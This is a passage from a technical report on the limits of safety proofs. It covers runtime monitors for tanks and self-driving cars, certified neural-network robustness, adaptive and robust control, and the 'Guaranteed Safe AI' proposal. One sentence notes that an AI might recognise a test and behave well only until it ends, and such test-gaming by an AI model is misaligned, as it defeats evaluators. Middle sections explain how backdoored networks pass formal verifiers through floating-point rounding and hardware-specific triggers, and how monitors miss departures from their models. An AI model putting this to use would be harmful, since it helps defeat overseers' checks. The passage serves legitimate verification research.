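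Mitsch and Platzer also prove what a fallback can achieve when a check fails. If the controller has chosen an unsafe action, the fallback can replace it before it takes effect, and the system stays safe. When the physical model fails, they prove only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had stepped in at the start of the violation and the physics had then followed the model. By the time a measurement reveals the violation, however, the car has already moved, and "there is no way of reverting time", as Mitsch and Platzer write. The physics has also already departed from the model.

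Seshia and colleagues recommended a similar approach, which they call introspective environment modelling. Designers look for a set of assumptions about the surroundings that is enough to guarantee the required property and that the system can check efficiently while running. If possible, the system should also be able to explain to a human operator why it can no longer give the guarantee. Seshia and colleagues reported that designers could extract such assumptions in simple cases, but that making this practical needed more research.

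They add that A should ideally be as weak as possible, so that the system doesn't raise alarms about harmless departures. The tank monitor above would raise an alarm over a small leak, which lowers the level faster than the model permits but cannot cause an overflow. The level will stay below 92 if it rises by at most 2 litres between readings with the drain shut and never rises with the drain open.

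A can be too weak. The weakest assumption that keeps the tank safe allows every pattern of inflow that leaves the level below 92, so a monitor could detect a violation only when the level had reached 92. Seshia and colleagues accept that A may have to be stronger to be easy to check and understand. It also has to be stronger for the monitor to give any warning.

### When an alarm helps

A monitor can prevent harm from a departure only if the departure shows in a variable the monitor measures, shows early enough for the system to act, and the fallback is safe in conditions outside the model.

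Poison in the tank, the earlier example, never changes the level, so checking the level cannot detect it. Similarly, exhaust fumes leaking into a car would not change the speeds and distances in an RSS monitor, so the monitor would not detect them.

A monitor may miss a departure from the model even in a variable it measures, if the sensor is inaccurate. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 0.3 litres either way, two readings can show a rise of 2.6 litres when the true rise is only 2. The monitor has to allow for this, so an inflow of 2.4 litres a second may pass a single check. Over ten seconds, though, the same inflow adds 24 litres instead of at most 20, a difference too large to be gauge error. Mitsch and Platzer discuss harder cases, in which the monitor cannot directly measure the quantities that determine the model's accuracy and has to infer them from how other variables change over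 time.

Whether a monitor's warning comes in time depends on how close the system already is to danger. If a storm brings 2.4 litres a second into a tank holding 60 litres, an accurate gauge triggers an alarm long before the level becomes dangerous. After the burst main, the monitor correctly reports a violation when the reading jumps from 89 to 94 litres, but the level passed 92 four tenths of a second earlier. Similarly, when the front car hits the boulder, the rear car's sensors may immediately detect that the front car is slowing too sharply, but at 40.4 metres the rear car is already too close to stop. Ice may not be detectable until the car brakes, so Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car test its brakes occasionally and slow down before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather.

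The clogged drain shows how a fallback can fail when it depends on the part that has already failed. Suppose leaves have cut the drain's capacity to 1 litre a second, the inflow is 1.7, and the level rises from 90.2 to 90.9 with the drain open. The predicted change was a fall of at least a litre, so the monitor sounds the alarm while the level is still below 92. Opening the drain as a fallback would achieve nothing, because it is already open. A valve that shuts off the inlet would work, because it doesn't depend on the drain. In a car on ice, a fallback that brakes hard relies on the friction the car has just lost. Even a successful emergency stop may be dangerous if it leaves the car on a level crossing. In Tempe, Uber relied on the car's human operator as the fallback.

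Recent work treats these checks as a requirement for deployment. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, list perfect models of the robot and its surroundings among the assumptions that fail in practice. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a deployed vehicle must continuously determine whether its validated assumptions still hold and what any change means for safety. A ModelPlex check is narrower because it can detect that a transition didn't fit the model but doesn't necessarily show why. The tank monitor could respond the same way to a burst main, a split in the tank's wall and a broken gauge, although each needs a different fallback.

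Gansch and Adee expect protection built into the vehicle to do little about gaps in the model's vocabulary, because designers can give it only the knowledge they already have. They consider observation after release better suited to finding these gaps, since engineers can study surprising events and add what was missing. Such observation could have revealed the problem with pedestrians in Tempe if someone had noticed earlier, harmless cases in which the software misjudged people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. This works only if such cases occur before a fatal one and the vehicle records enough for an engineer to recognise them.

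## Certified neural networks: changes of input and computer arithmetic outside the certificate

Self-driving cars generally use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, so a safe-distance rule may depend on whether a network can tell a pedestrian from a bicycle. The network takes the brightness of each pixel as a number between 0 and 1, computes a score for every possible answer, and gives the answer with the highest score. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can alter the answer. A robustness certificate rules this out for a single image x, by proving that the network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance ε of x.

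The distance ε is a disturbance bound, like the limit on the tank's inflow. Researchers usually measure it either by the largest change in any one pixel or by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A certificate covers any change within ε, whether it comes from dust, sensor noise or deliberate tampering. But the image may change by more than ε, and the computer that runs the network may not calculate exactly as the proof assumes.

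### A certificate for two pixels

Consider a network with two inputs and one score:

s = 2·relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂),

where relu replaces negative values by zero. The network answers "yes" if s is positive and "no" otherwise. At x = (1, 0) the score is 1, so the answer is yes. We want to prove that it stays yes when neither input changes by more than 0.1.

The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a range of values through each step of the calculation. With x₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1], both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [0.8, 1.2]. These values are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4 and at most 2 × 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.6. The lower bound is positive, so the answer is certified.

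The true range is narrower, because the lower bound combines the smallest sum, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the largest difference, which needs x₁ = 1.1. No single input can produce both. When both relus receive positive values, the score is x₁ + 3x₂, which runs from 0.6 to 1.4 on this set. Like other over-approximations, the intervals can cause false alarms. If each input may change by 0.2, they give a lower bound of −0.2, although the score never falls below 0.2. Intervals can certify this network for any ε below 1/6, but its answer is stable for any ε below 1/4.

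Interval propagation is called incomplete because it sometimes fails to settle whether a property holds. A complete verifier settles every case, given enough time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presented a complete verifier called MIPVerify, which turns the question into an optimisation problem that it solves with a commercial solver. MIPVerify could verify a network with over 100,000 units.

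Another incomplete method uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change. For this network the constant is 4 if distance means the larger of the changes in the two inputs. A score of 1 can therefore fall by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 within the set.

### Valid certificates for wrong answers

At x = (1, −0.4), the score is −0.2 and the answer flips to no. This does not contradict the certificate, because the second coordinate has changed by four times the permitted amount. The flip matters if a person would still regard the original and changed inputs as the same picture.

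A certificate that covers only small changes to each pixel leaves out most rotations, stickers and changes of lighting. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moving the edge between a black area and a white one sideways by a single pixel changes the pixels along it by 1, the largest change possible. Dimming a photograph by a tenth changes a pixel of brightness 0.8 by 0.08, about ten times 2/255, a limit researchers often use for small colour images.

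The network can also receive a certificate for its answer to the altered picture. At x = (1, −0.9), intervals with the same ε of 0.1 put the score between −2.1 and −1.1, which certifies the answer "no". If the picture still shows what it showed at (1, 0), that answer is wrong even though the certificate is valid.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced such images deliberately. Their "Shadow Attack" searches for a large change that leads to a wrong answer with a strong certificate. To keep the image looking natural, it penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in overall colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result often resembles a soft shadow.

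One method Ghiasi and colleagues attacked was randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes a vote. A stronger majority lets it certify a larger distance, so they searched for altered images whose noisy copies mostly received the same wrong label. In one example, a black swan was labelled a hook. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, the altered images had larger certified distances on average than the originals at all four noise levels, for instance 0.65 against 0.47. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the altered images had a larger average only at the lowest noise level, and the difference was slight. At the highest noise level, the average was 0.64 for altered images and 1.04 for originals, so a user who trusted only the strongest certificates would have had some protection.

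They also attacked networks trained to do well under interval propagation. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, nine small networks gave a wrong answer with a certificate for 33 per cent of the altered images on average, and a right answer with a certificate for only 28 per cent of the unaltered ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates remain "technically correct". The change from the original image exceeded the certified bound, and the certified property compares the network's answers only with each other, not with what the picture shows. A certificate therefore doesn't detect a wrong answer that stays the same within the bound. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also notes that certification cannot distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, and shows that certificates can help an attacker by revealing a distance within which no change to the image will alter the network's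 answer. Its attack uses this information to search for the smallest misleading changes, and found them 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks.

### Rotations, camera angles and everything else

A larger ε would include more of these changes, but few networks could pass the test. A better approach is to certify the network against a particular kind of change. Suppose dimming the two-pixel picture multiplies both inputs by a number k between 0.5 and 1. Dimming (1, 0) by half gives (0.5, 0), a distance of 0.5, which is twice the distance at which the network's answer stops being stable. Yet the score at (k, 0) is 2k − k = k, which is positive throughout this range. The network is therefore provably robust to dimming this picture, even though some other changes of the same size would alter its answer.

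Methods for rotation work similarly. They let an angle vary within limits and calculate what values the pixels can take, so the disturbance bound is in degrees. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA certify networks against small amounts of rotation, translation, scaling and shearing. They report that their tool is faster and more precise than earlier ones.

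Moving the camera is harder to model. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses homographies, the transformations that relate two views of a flat surface. Some earlier methods handled only two-dimensional transformations, and others required a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the scene. A homography might suit a road sign or a runway, but it does not describe how a pedestrian's appearance changes with viewpoint.

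These certificates cover changes that the older ones excluded, but only if someone has listed them. Certifying each change separately is not enough, because changes can combine. The two-pixel network keeps its answer if either input changes by 0.2 or if the picture is dimmed by half. Both changes together can turn the input into (0.5, −0.2), where the score is −0.1 and the answer flips.

It is hard to list every change that matters without also including changes that should alter the label. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) defines the set to verify as the inputs that "we expect" to get the same label as x. This is the right set, but the definition relies on human judgement, and the paper notes that researchers normally replace it with a ball around x. An exact definition would have to specify which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, in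 any clothing, weather or light. A mathematical rule that did this would already solve the problem the network was trained to solve. A set containing every possible image would be easy to define, but only a network that always gives the same answer could pass.

For a narrow task, the list may still be good enough. If a camera is bolted to an aircraft, engineers can measure how far it tilts during landing and justify a limit on rotation, much as the steel plate justified a limit on the tank's inflow. They would find it harder to justify a claim that only rotation alters the picture.

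### Rounding

The second gap is that most verifiers reason about networks as if computers calculated with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of binary digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53, so above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers, and 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, (10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 gives 2020.

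Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute MIPVerify's claims. They dimmed an image that MIPVerify had certified until the certificate only just held. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, and added tiny random variations to try to make the network give that answer when run on a real computer. They tested 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images on each of five implementations of the same networks. The attack worked in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded most often, in 32 of 64 cases, on an implementation that used a fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors.

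These images were chosen to lie almost exactly on the boundary of what the verifier could certify. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of the dimmed digits because its bounds were conservative enough to cover the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard argue that a complete verifier can't guarantee the same protection by adding a safety margin, such as proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 but claiming it only at 0.09999, because someone who designs the network can make the errors much larger. They designed such a network, and CROWN wrongly certified it too.

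Zombori and colleagues also let the attacker design the network. They built one in which a neuron calculates ω − ω + 1 for some huge number ω. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify's solvers add the numbers in an order that its users cannot easily control, and they got 0. The verifier therefore missed a whole region in which the network gives a different answer. This happened with all three solvers and all 8,500 combinations of settings tried.

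Such a huge number is easy to spot, so they spread it over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights, and the attack still nearly always worked. They then hid the construction in a network that reads handwritten digits. The altered network passed verification exactly as the original did, but anyone could trigger arbitrary behaviour by brightening the top left pixel. They expect other attacks to be possible, though very small random changes to the weights defeat this one.

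### The same network on different hardware

MIPVerify calculates carelessly, in the sense that it doesn't keep track of its own rounding errors. Careful verifiers do, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász (2025), in slides on *No Soundness in the Real World*, a paper he wrote with Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, shows that this is not enough either. His example adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision:

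| Order of addition | Computer's result | Careful interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and all three intervals contain it. But if the verifier adds the two ones first and the device that runs the network adds them last, the verifier's interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2, while the device gets 2⁵³. The bound is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but it excludes the value the device computes.

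A network can use such differences to detect where it is running. For example, d = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which keeps only 24 binary digits. If someone changes the two-pixel network's score from s to s − 2(1 − d), the score stays the same in double precision, and the certificate for (1, 0) still holds. In single precision the score drops by 2, so every yes in the certified set becomes a no. The order of addition can also serve as a trigger, because ordinary processors and graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders.

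Szász and his co-authors used detectors of this kind to build networks with backdoors that appear only in a particular deployment. They concluded that none of the existing verifiers was sound for floating-point networks, and that a network has to be verified together with the environment it will run in. The attacker must control the network's weights, so the attacks are a realistic worry for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether to trust it, but much less of a worry for a company that trains its own.

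### Adding rounding to the proof

A textbook bound on the rounding error holds for every order of addition, so the order does not have to be known in advance. When a computer adds n numbers, the error is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For Szász's three numbers this is just over 2, so the bound allows anything from about 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, which covers all three of the computer's results. However, the interval is wider, and in a large network the extra width could make the certificate useless.

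Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured both the danger of rounding and what it takes to guard against it. Murray started with a certifier that others had formally verified and that does its own calculations exactly. It certifies an answer if the winning score leads every other score by more than L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the lead. This check is conservative, which might leave enough slack to absorb any rounding in the network.

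Murray found false certificates for all three networks he tried, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. His search found none for ordinary test images at the distances normally used for these networks, though it could have missed some. This supports a possible defense of the older verifiers, that rounding is negligible in networks nobody has tampered with.

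He then tampered with the networks. In the one for handwritten digits, he added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but single-precision numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding loses much of the fine detail. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

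A larger Lipschitz constant would not fix this, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray keeps the old constant and adds a separate allowance. In outline, the winning score must now lead by more than L·ε + D, where D limits how far rounding can move the lead anywhere within ε of the image. The new check rejected every certificate he had shown to be false. It cost few correct ones except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. He compared it with ERAN, which he describes as the only other public verifier of this kind for networks of that size. At single precision, ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the networks to its own allowance for rounding. (Szász's conclusion that no verifier was sound in 2025 presumably rests on a stricter standard than Murray's description of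 ERAN.)

A better model of the computer can therefore close the arithmetic gap, whereas no list of image changes can close the gap left by changes of input. People designed floating-point arithmetic and published its rules, so a verifier can include them exactly. Murray's theorems still assume that every operation rounds to the nearest number and that the network uses simple functions such as relu, which need no rounding. He extends the theory to systems that replace extremely small results with zero, but without a machine-checked proof. The program he tested is separate, unverified Python code. The processor must also follow the published rules, which is the same kind of assumption as those about hidden processor state in seL4.

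Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem instead by restricting the network to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is 0.01 and a device computes 0.6000001, rounding to the nearest step gives 0.60, as it would on any other device whose errors are small enough. They add that researchers know less about training robust networks of this kind.

Verifier developers have so far settled on a more modest solution for comparing their tools. Their annual competition used to accept a counterexample that broke the rules by a small margin, to allow for rounding. But one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2026 the organisers therefore ran every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of a standard program. The input had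 to lie inside the permitted set, with no tolerance. If the output broke the property, also with no tolerance, any tool that had claimed a proof lost 150 points, compared with the 10 points awarded for a correct result. If the output only came within 10⁻⁴ of breaking the property, the tool that found the counterexample got full points and no tool lost any.

The competition checks counterexamples by running the network in a fixed program, which holds verifiers to the network as a real computer runs it, even though many of them reason about real numbers. The check exposes a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. Otherwise, the false proof earns the same 10 points as a true one. Ladner and colleagues concede that fixing the program makes verdicts on borderline cases reproducible but not independent of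 the implementation, so a counterexample that counts in the competition may fail on a different machine.

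## Bounding effects without naming causes: adaptive and robust control

Murray allowed for rounding by bounding only its effect on a score. Control engineers can similarly prove that a machine stays stable despite whole components that nobody has described, as long as the combined effect of those components is small enough. Adaptive control, a neighbouring field, shows what can happen to a proof without such a bound.

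### A controller that tunes itself

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, so it can control a machine whose characteristics nobody knows exactly. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the early work to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots for aircraft that fly in widely varying conditions. The first popular adjustment rule could cause instability. By about 1980, researchers had replaced it with rules that had stability proofs.

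A small example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a machine's output y responds to a control signal u according to

ẏ = −ay + 2u,

where ẏ is the rate at which y changes and a is an unknown constant. The engineer wants y to follow a reference model, ẏₘ = −3yₘ + 3r, where r is the command. The controller sends u = ky + 1.5r. With the setting k* = (a − 3)/2, the machine would behave exactly like the model, but nobody knows a, so nobody knows k* either. The controller therefore measures the error e = y − yₘ and adjusts k at the rate

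k̇ = −ey.

Let V = e² + 2(k − k*)². Substituting the equations gives V̇ = −6e², so V never increases, and neither the error nor the setting can grow without limit. The proof holds for every value of the unknown constant a.

But the calculation depends on the form of the equation. This machine has one internal state, and the control signal acts directly on its rate of change. The general proofs allowed for more states, but Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that they all required the designer to know an upper limit on the number of states and the machine's relative degree. The relative degree is roughly how many times one must differentiate the output before the control signal appears, which is once for the machine above.

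### The Rohrs counterexample

Engineers write s for differentiation, so ẏ = −y + 2u becomes y = 2/(s + 1) · u. Rohrs and colleagues simulated this machine with an extra component that the controller's designer had left out:

y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u.

The second factor adds two internal states and raises the relative degree from one to three. Leaving it out looks reasonable because it passes slow signals almost unchanged and settles about fifteen times faster than the rest of the machine. The reference model was 3/(s + 3), as above. The controller adjusted k, which started at −0.65, and the multiplier of r, which started at 1.14.

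In some runs, a disturbance was also present in the measured output. The simulations gave these results, with time in seconds:

| Command | Disturbance in the measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable within 10 minutes |
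| 0 | 3 | unstable within 20 minutes |

In the last run, the command is zero, so the reference model's output is zero and the controller treats its whole reading, z = y + 3, as error. The strength of the feedback is κ = −k. If κ changes slowly, the machine settles where y = −2κz, which gives z = 3/(1 + 2κ). The adjustment rule then increases κ at the rate z² = 9/(1 + 2κ)². The reading shrinks as κ grows but never reaches zero, so κ never stops growing.

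This drift would not destabilize the machine in the proof, because a one-state machine is stable under feedback of any strength. The machine with the extra component becomes unstable once κ passes 17.03. According to the formula, κ takes about 13 minutes to reach that value, and the output appears settled for most of that time. A disturbance a tenth as large would take a hundred times as long. Rohrs and colleagues stress that even a very small disturbance causes instability if it lasts long enough.

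The first run failed differently. At 16.1 radians a second, or about two and a half cycles a second, the machine responds exactly half a cycle late, so the controller's corrections reinforce the error they should reduce. The output became unstable even though the controller's settings were still in a range that would have been safe if they had stayed fixed. At 8 radians a second, the delay is shorter, and the adjustments settled.

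The proofs covered every value of the parameters but not an extra state or a persistent disturbance in the measurement. Rohrs and colleagues considered both unavoidable in practice, because every physical machine has some fast behaviour that its model omits and electrical hum gets into measurements. In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. In the 1985 version, they accepted the algorithms where engineers can guarantee stability some other way, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

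Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, gave a different explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant command can determine only one setting, so when the controller adjusts two, they can drift together without affecting how well the system follows the command. He recommended either using a command that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both, or switching off the adaptation when the signals are uninformative. This explains the drift well and gives engineers something to check. But Rohrs and colleagues note that a varying command is not enough by itself, because the command in the first run passed the usual test for an informative signal and still caused instability.

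### One block for everything left out

Robust control starts from the assumption that the model is wrong. In the example, an engineer would write the real machine as

y = 2/(s + 1) · (1 + Δ) · u,

where the block Δ stands for the whole difference between the model and the machine. The engineer does not try to describe Δ, only to limit its gain, the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. (The size of a signal here is the square root of its squared value added up over time.)

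The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, says that a feedback loop of two stable systems with gains m and δ is stable if mδ < 1. To see why, suppose a signal of size z enters Δ. What comes out has size at most δz, and after passing through the rest of the loop it has size at most mδz. If signals from outside contribute at most d, then

z ≤ mδz + d, and so z ≤ d/(1 − mδ).

Suppose the controller keeps k fixed at −1, the ideal setting for the modelled machine. Everything in the loop except Δ is then −2/(s + 3), which has a gain of 2/3, so the loop is stable for every stable Δ with a gain below 1.5. If the gain of Δ is 1.2, for example, then mδ is 0.8 and z is at most five times d. The component that Rohrs and colleagues added corresponds to a Δ with a gain of about 1.16, so the theorem covers it, even though the calculation of the limit used no information about that component.

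The small-gain theorem could not have proved the adaptive controller stable. Rohrs and colleagues proved that the controller's adjustment mechanism has infinite gain, so the small-gain test fails for any nonzero Δ. The stability proofs of the time instead required that part of the loop never respond more than a quarter of a cycle late. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) noted that small neglected time constants can destroy this property. At high frequencies, engineers often know little about the timing of a machine's response but can still bound its size.

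A single limit on the size of Δ is stricter than necessary for fast signals, because the rest of the loop amplifies them much less than slow ones. With k = −1, Δ may be as large as √(9 + ω²)/2 at ω radians a second. This limit is about 1.5 for very slow signals and about 15 at 30 radians a second. A half-second delay in the control signal makes Δ as large as 2 at some frequencies, which exceeds a single limit of 1.5 but is well within the limit that varies with frequency.

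The refinement also allows stronger feedback. If the engineer knows only that the gain of Δ is at most 1.16, the theorem guarantees stability up to a feedback strength of about 3.2. Knowing the size of Δ at each frequency raises the guaranteed limit to 17.02, almost the true limit of 17.03. The two limits are rarely so close, because the theorem uses no information about timing and its guarantee must therefore hold for the worst possible timing.

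### What the block cannot include

Of the methods considered so far, this one probably comes closest to answering the argument that nobody can foresee everything. The same proof holds whether the neglected part is a stretching belt, a slow valve or a software delay, so it doesn't require a list of causes. Similarly, the tank's proof covered rain and the seL4 proof covered predictors, although neither cause appeared explicitly in the proofs.

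But the engineer still has to decide where the block attaches. Here Δ receives the control signal and adds something to it. Such a block does not cover a gust of wind that pushes on the machine when the control signal is zero, so the gust needs its own bound as a disturbance. If two machines share a weak power supply, so that one slows down when the other works hard, giving each machine its own Δ leaves out the connection between them.

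The size limit also excludes some simple faults. If an electrician connects a motor the wrong way round, it turns in the opposite direction, which makes Δ equal to −2. Its magnitude exceeds 1.5 even for slow signals, and the loop is unstable. The stability theorem can also remain true while a motor overheats and catches fire, because overheating may leave all the modelled signals unchanged.

Engineers usually justify the size of the bound by driving the machine with sine waves of different frequencies and comparing its response with the model's. In the Rohrs example, the extra component reduces the output by less than half a per cent at 1 radian a second, so a test at that frequency would show almost nothing. At 16.1 radians a second, it more than halves the output and doubles the lag from about a quarter of a cycle to half a cycle. Engineers can test several machines in different conditions,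 take the largest discrepancy at each frequency and add a margin. Physical arguments help at frequencies too high to test, since a heavy object hardly responds to very fast pushes.

Such tests can show that a size limit is too small, but not that it will still be large enough after ten years of wear. The limit is part of the coverage premise, but one curve of permitted error against frequency is much easier to test than a claim to have considered every possible event. Anderson and Gevers write in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control* that models of machines are "virtually never exact", so the limit also has to be above zero.

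### Repairing adaptive control

Researchers had published examples of instability in adaptive control before Rohrs and colleagues did. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites one from 1979. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two main kinds of repair from the 1980s. One keeps the adjustment rule and relies on informative commands, as Åström suggested. The other changes the rule so that, for example, the controller stops adjusting when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance, pulls its settings back towards a fixed value, or caps them.

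In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) capped the Rohrs machine's feedback strength at 16.7. They proved that all signals then stay bounded for any bounded command and any initial feedback strength below the cap. When they simulated the command from the first run, the feedback strength took about 23 minutes to approach the cap and then stayed near it. Without the cap, the simulated machine became unstable.

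The cap of 16.7 works because it is just below 17.03, and calculating 17.03 requires knowing the neglected component. For other machines, the theorem covers a class of neglected components that remain stable when the feedback is fixed at the cap. The cap must also be high enough to include a good setting for every possible value of the unknown parameter. An engineer therefore has to know enough about the neglected component and the unknown parameter to choose a cap between the two limits, if one exists.

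Their result also does not fully repair the counterexample. They adjust one setting, whereas Rohrs and colleagues adjusted two, and they include no measurement disturbance in their equations. Bounded signals can also still be inaccurate. With a constant command of 10, their simulated machine repeated the same cycle indefinitely instead of settling.

Some later methods seemed to do without assumptions about the machine. They switch between candidate controllers according to how well each fits the data so far. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007) report the claim that such a method needs no "prior assumption on the plant", which may be of any order, stable or unstable, linear or not. But switching cannot help if none of the candidates can control the machine, so the method still assumes that at least one can. Anderson and Gevers also mention that with an unknown machine, one cannot tell in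 advance whether the desired performance is achievable, and that signals may become extremely large before the controller finds good settings.

In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) judged that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control. He reviewed several approaches whose flaws were not immediately apparent, including the early adjustment rule and the algorithms Rohrs and colleagues studied. Another approach was deficient because a model identified from data may be accurate enough for one controller and not for the next. It assumed that the model remains valid whatever controller the machine has, so a change that looks like an improvement can cause instability. The choice of controller also affects how large Δ can safely be, because a stronger controller can make a previously harmless error important. Anderson thought that confidence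 in adaptive control required explaining such failures and finding remedies.

### Learned models and controllers

The same methods now apply to controllers that use neural networks. One can treat a network as a block whose gain is its Lipschitz constant. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that small-gain tests of this kind can stay the same size however many layers the network has. But reducing a whole network to one number discards structure that might have helped the proof. More detailed descriptions keep this structure but become difficult to compute for large networks, especially when the machine also has unmodelled parts.

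*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves a stability result for an adaptive controller whose model is incomplete. The machine's next output is the model's prediction plus random noise and an unmodelled term η. If Y stands for the relevant outputs and U for the control signals, the theorem requires

|η| ≤ δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖).

Then there is some positive threshold δ₀ such that the adaptive system remains stable whenever δ is at most δ₀. The theorem makes no assumption about what causes η. When the model is a neural network, η can include the whole difference between the network and the real machine.

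This result addresses the weakness of the 1980 proofs, although it has further conditions on the noise and the machine. The threshold depends on the model and those conditions, so the engineer cannot choose it freely. The engineer must also show that the network's error stays below the limit at every output and control signal the machine might reach. This is easier because the limit grows with the signals, but measurements can support the claim only in the range where someone has run the machine. A neural network can be badly wrong outside that range, and an adaptive controller still looking for good settings may drive the machine there.

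## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs against a model of the world

The proofs discussed so far each concern one kind of system, such as a protocol or a car. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the method to AI systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Seshia and Abate, whose verification work appears earlier in this report. They argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence in such systems. Testers can miss serious faults, and an AI that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends.

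### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal combines the AI with three other components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Its guarantee may be a proof that the specification always holds, an upper limit on the probability of violating it, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider, to mean any important requirement on the system's behaviour.

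Suppose an AI plans the pumping at a waterworks and proposes a new schedule every hour. The world model predicts water levels and pressures, and the specification forbids overflows and low pressure at the hospital. If the verifier approves the schedule, the pumps follow it; otherwise a simpler controller takes over. Advocates call this arrangement a gatekeeper. The verifier examines only the schedule, so nobody has to understand how the AI produced it. This is an advantage because researchers cannot yet explain most of what happens inside a large neural network.

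Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no model, and assumptions about the world are hidden in the AI's training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 2, a machine learns models of causes and effects, and people test them against models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, human experts audit the learned models fully. Level 4 relies on the laws of physics, and Level 5 relies on proofs for all possible worlds.

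"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks specifications, from the opinions of human judges up to a complete statement of everything people might want. One level in between combines a logical formula with neural networks that recognise concepts the formula mentions, such as harm. The formula is exact, but what it forbids depends on networks that may misclassify their inputs. The same difficulty arises in defining which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

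### What the definition requires of the model

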